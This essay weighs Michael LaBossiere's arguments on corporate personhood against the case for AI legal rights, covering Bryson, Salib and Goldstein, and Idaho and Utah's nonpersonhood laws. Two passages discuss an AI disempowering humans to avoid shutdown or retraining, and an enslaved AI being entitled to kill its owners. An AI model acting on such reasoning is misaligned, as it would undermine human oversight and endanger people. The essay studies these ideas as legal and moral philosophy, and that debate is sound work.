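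The word "person" may matter more to LaBossiere than it does to lawyers. According to *Corporate Personhood*, a reference entry on business ethics, critics of the idea often take "persons" to mean the same as "people". LaBossiere uses the two words interchangeably. In the June essay he says that corporations are legally persons and then that the Supreme Court gives them the rights of "actual people". Romney's remark caused some of the same confusion. When a heckler objected to it in 2011, Romney explained that everything corporations earn ultimately goes to people. He meant the human beings behind the company, and LaBossiere also thinks we should look to them.

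## If the law grants rights to corporations, should it grant them to AI?

LaBossiere does not seem to have written an essay comparing AI with corporations, but his separate essays on them share the premise that nobody may own a person. In June 2026 he complained that the Supreme Court gives corporations "all the advantageous and convenient rights of actual people" while ignoring that it is illegal in the United States to own a person. Three months earlier, in the essay on sex robots, he had said that people intend to own AI systems and make them do unpleasant work, and that the more intelligent these systems are, the more clearly they would be slaves.

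### One premise, two conclusions

He uses this premise in opposite directions. He argues that corporations are not persons, since investors own them, and that nobody may own an intelligent robot, since it would be a person.

Someone could swap the two patterns and argue that AI systems are not persons because companies buy and sell them every day. LaBossiere would surely reject this argument, and rightly, because being legally owned does not show that something isn't a person. A Virginia planter could have argued the same way in 1850 about the people he owned.

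His argument about corporations therefore depends on the stronger claim that owning one is morally acceptable. Most people would agree, but largely because they assume a corporation has no mind and owning it wrongs nobody, which is close to what LaBossiere is trying to prove. The slavery argument works better as a charge of inconsistency against anyone who says corporations have constitutional rights because they are people.

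In another essay, on whether a machine can be a slave, LaBossiere defines slavery as the ownership of one person by another. A slave can therefore be paid. The Janissaries, slave soldiers of the Ottoman Empire, received pay and lived better than many of the sultan's free subjects, so a company could not free a robot just by paying it. He thinks it is wrong to treat animals as property, but he would not usually call it slavery, because most animals lack the capacities of people. Similarly, denying a dog freedom of religion does not oppress it, because a dog cannot practise a religion. He doesn't extend this point to corporations, but it seems to apply to a company like Hobby Lobby, which cannot be enslaved or have its faith violated if it has no mind.

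In *AI Apocalypse Robot Rebellion* (2024), LaBossiere describes what he calls a paradox of AI. The dream is to build an AI at least as capable as a human. Such an AI would seem to have a human's moral status, but much of its appeal to employers is that they could own it instead of paying it. He allows that some employers might still hire AI workers on fair terms, for instance where conditions would kill a human.

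In a July 2026 essay, much of which also appears in Sci Phi Journal, LaBossiere also draws on John Locke's view that anyone who tries to enslave another person starts a war with that person. He concludes that enslaved AIs would be entitled to kill the humans responsible. Engineers might prevent a revolt by building AIs that wanted to be slaves, but he calls that morally horrific.

In *Clones Should Not Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) argues that we should avoid manufacturing moral subjects by building robots without the traits that would make them so. This would keep the problem from arising, and it differs from building willing slaves because such robots would have no moral claims to override. Her advice is hard to combine with LaBossiere's test, though. If the ability to converse makes a machine a person, a company that followed both of them would have to stop making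 its chatbots better at conversation, which many of its customers pay for.

### What a share buys

The usual reply to the slavery argument is that shareholders own their shares, not the corporation. *Why Aren't Corporation-People Seen as Slaves?* (2012) recommends a novel that helps test this reply, *The Unincorporated Man* by Dani and Eytan Kollin. In the novel, every human being is a kind of company that sells shares in its future earnings to raise money. People who no longer hold a majority of their own shares lose a good deal of control over their lives.

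An investor who bought 51% of a child could hardly defend himself by saying that he owned only shares, because the shares would give him control over the child. Shareholders also have plenty of control over an ordinary company, since together they can replace its directors, approve its sale or vote to dissolve it. This is harmless if the company has no life of its own, but a robot that was a person would have one. If its maker put it inside a company and sold the shares, the robot would be no freer than if the investors owned it directly, even though they could truthfully say that none of them owned a robot.

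Lawyers can also reply that legal persons need not have every right that humans have, as Boyle (2024) points out in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* The wording of the US Constitution allows this. The Fourteenth Amendment protects "any person", but the Thirteenth bans slavery without saying who can be a slave, and the First protects freedom of speech without saying whose. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on the First Amendment's wording when he agreed with the majority in Citizens United. On his reading, the amendment can protect a corporation's speech whether or not the corporation is a person, so LaBossiere's argument about owning persons does not apply.

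Some judges have treated personhood as all or nothing. In a 2015 case about two captive chimpanzees, Justice Barbara Jaffe of New York wrote that the law has no "in-between" position of personhood for the purpose of establishing rights. Corporations fit that view poorly, since they can sue but cannot vote.

### Convenient for whom?

LaBossiere's ownership objection is much weaker if "person" is just a legal label for a useful set of rights. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* recommends using "people" for human beings and "persons" for artificial entities with legal rights. It follows the philosopher John Dewey, who argued a century ago that lawyers should stop looking for a real entity behind the corporation. The Business Ethics Blog mentions that a dead person's estate also needs legal standing, because otherwise nobody would own the property in it. Few people would think that an estate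 has a mind or that its executor is enslaving it.

Imagining the Digital Future's *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront* quotes Boyle saying we give corporations rights "not because we empathize with them, but because it's convenient." LaBossiere uses "convenient" as a criticism. If Boyle is right, LaBossiere can no longer call the law inconsistent, but he can still ask whom each right benefits. A company that could not own a warehouse would struggle to do business. Its right to spend money on elections is different, because its directors and shareholders could already spend their own money.

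His objection to owning intelligent robots still holds under this view of the law, because it depends on their moral status, which a legislature cannot remove by redefining a word. He would presumably also reject a definition of "people" that covers only humans, as another prejudice in favour of the organic.

### From can to should

The law already treats corporations as persons, so it could let a robot hold property or appear in court even though the robot isn't human. LaBossiere could use this precedent without approving of it. If judges have given rights to an entity that he thinks has no mind, they can hardly say that it is impossible to give rights to a machine that has one.

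Whether the law should grant rights to AI is a separate question, but lawyers may conflate the two. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* warns that law develops by analogy, and that advocates of AI personhood could build on existing legal authority about corporations or intelligent animals. The animal analogy is closer to LaBossiere's thinking because it starts from what a creature can do or feel. According to Mind Matters, George Dvorsky, the journalist who interviewed LaBossiere in 2018, wants personhood for whales, dolphins and elephants.

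The corporate analogy is mainly about usefulness. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* summarises the argument: legislators created corporate personhood so that complicated organisations could sign contracts, hold assets and bear liability. AI systems are becoming similarly complicated and may cause harm that no human intended, so legal personhood would settle who is responsible.

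If an AI were a legal person, a court could order it to pay a victim a million dollars, but the victim would get nothing if the AI had no money. Fines also deter companies partly because people inside them could lose money or their jobs, and those losses might not deter a program. In the same article, the Future of Life Institute quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI personhood could produce "corporations without humans", some of which might become extremely successful.

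### A trading program and a talking robot

A program may be able to get most of a company's legal rights without a new law. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, describes a method that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern worked out. Someone sets up two limited liability companies, puts a computer system in control of each, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. This leaves software in control of two companies that have no human members. The software need not be intelligent, and could be a short list of rules for buying shares when the price falls and selling when it rises.

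If usefulness is the standard, such a company might have the right to own shares, make contracts and go to court, as long as it had to keep enough money or insurance to pay its debts. There would be no obvious reason to give it freedom of religion. There might not be much reason to allow the company at all, since an ordinary company with a human manager can run the same rules and gives an injured customer someone to question.

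LaBossiere's criterion would give the program no rights, because it cannot converse. He compares an ordinary corporation to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside, but this company has no person inside it. If the company issued a political statement, LaBossiere could not trace the opinion to anyone in charge, so he would probably say that it was nobody's opinion and that no one had a right to express it through the company.

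Suppose a robot works in a warehouse and can discuss anything its colleagues bring up, including whether it wants to work there. Its owner is insured and pays for anything it breaks. Usefulness alone gives little reason to make this robot a legal person, and some reason not to, since an owner who has paid for a robot would not want it to be able to quit.

LaBossiere would put the robot's freedom first. It would be a person, so nobody could own it or make it work without its consent. He says that such an AI should have "rights matching its status" but doesn't list them. It would probably need several of the rights that companies have. A robot that could leave its job but could not rent a room, keep its wages or sue an employer who cheated it would not stay free for long. So although LaBossiere objects to corporate personhood, he may have to grant intelligent robots many of the same rights,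 for a different reason.

### Liability, safety and slavery

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant oppose legal personhood for robots mainly because they think it would harm people who already have rights. They worry that companies would use robots to shield themselves from liability.

The International Tin Council, an older kind of artificial person, shows how this could happen. This organisation of governments supported the price of tin until it ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments, but Britain's House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the governments were not liable for the debts because the Council was a separate legal person. A company could similarly avoid liability by giving a dangerous job to a robot that is a legal person and has very little money.

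This is a strong objection to making the trading program a person. It is less convincing for the warehouse robot, because the risk that its employer will evade a debt does not justify owning someone. Legislators could require the employer to insure it instead.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose keeping humans safe by giving some AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They imagine an AI that has its own goals and can plan but has no legal rights. Humans may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, so it has a reason to disempower them first. Humans can see this, so they have a reason to act first too. Each side would be better off if both held back, but neither can trust the other. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade, in small deals at first, and each would then have something to lose from a fight.

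LaBossiere recommends something similar in his July essay, where he says that one way to avoid a robot revolt is not to enslave the robots. But his robots revolt because they resent their treatment, while Salib and Goldstein's AI might resent nothing and still need resources for its goals. On Salib and Goldstein's argument, an AI that could plan a takeover but had no mind would have a claim to legal rights, though LaBossiere would say it had no moral claim. LaBossiere would also count a gentle, conversational robot as a person even if it could never threaten anyone, but Salib and Goldstein's safety argument would give little reason to free it.

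The safety argument is also weaker for very capable AIs. Trade keeps the peace only while each side gains more from trading than from fighting, and an AI that could do everything better and more cheaply than humans might gain very little from trading with them. By then it might also own a lot of property.

Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard pay more attention than LaBossiere does to a distinction that his two arguments need. They say the law recognises fictional persons, such as corporations, and non-fictional persons, meaning individual human beings. Governments can limit or withdraw a fictional person's rights, but humans have some rights that governments may not take away, including the right not to be a slave.

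They ask which classification of AI would make the law most coherent in the long run. They think treating the systems that existed in 2025 as objects is adequate, but they tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for at least some advanced systems. Fictional personhood would solve some problems for these systems and create others. They also expect hybrids of the categories to fail, so they disagree with those who want to assemble a new bundle of rights for each kind of AI.

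Their scheme would suit LaBossiere fairly well. The law could, without contradiction, still let investors own companies while forbidding anyone to own an intelligent robot, because only non-fictional persons would have the right not to be slaves. But he would have to give up the slavery argument against corporate personhood, and he would probably still dislike calling a corporation any kind of person.

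### Idaho, Utah and Argentina

Some American states have already denied legal personhood to AI. Liebman (2026) begins *Legislating Nonpersonhood* with Tammy Nichols, an Idaho representative who warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. That year, Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024.

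*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with these laws have also declared embryos to be people. Some supporters of embryo personhood argue that an embryo has the potential to become a person. The same reasoning might cover AI, if one accepts predictions that it will come to share human characteristics. LaBossiere doesn't rely on potential, though he wanted the law to be ready for a robot that qualified as a person. Idaho's law rules out personhood for such a robot in advance, whatever its abilities.

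These bans probably would not stop the arrangement with two companies, because the legal persons there are the companies, not the software. In 2025, an Ohio legislator introduced a more thorough bill, which would forbid AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, quotes its chairman, Max Tegmark, as saying that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

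LaBossiere does not discuss the proposal in his essays on robots or corporations. He would presumably object to calling such a company a person, as he does with Apple and Hobby Lobby. He would have a more serious objection if the AI running the company could converse as people do, because the AI would then be a person by his test and the company might own it.
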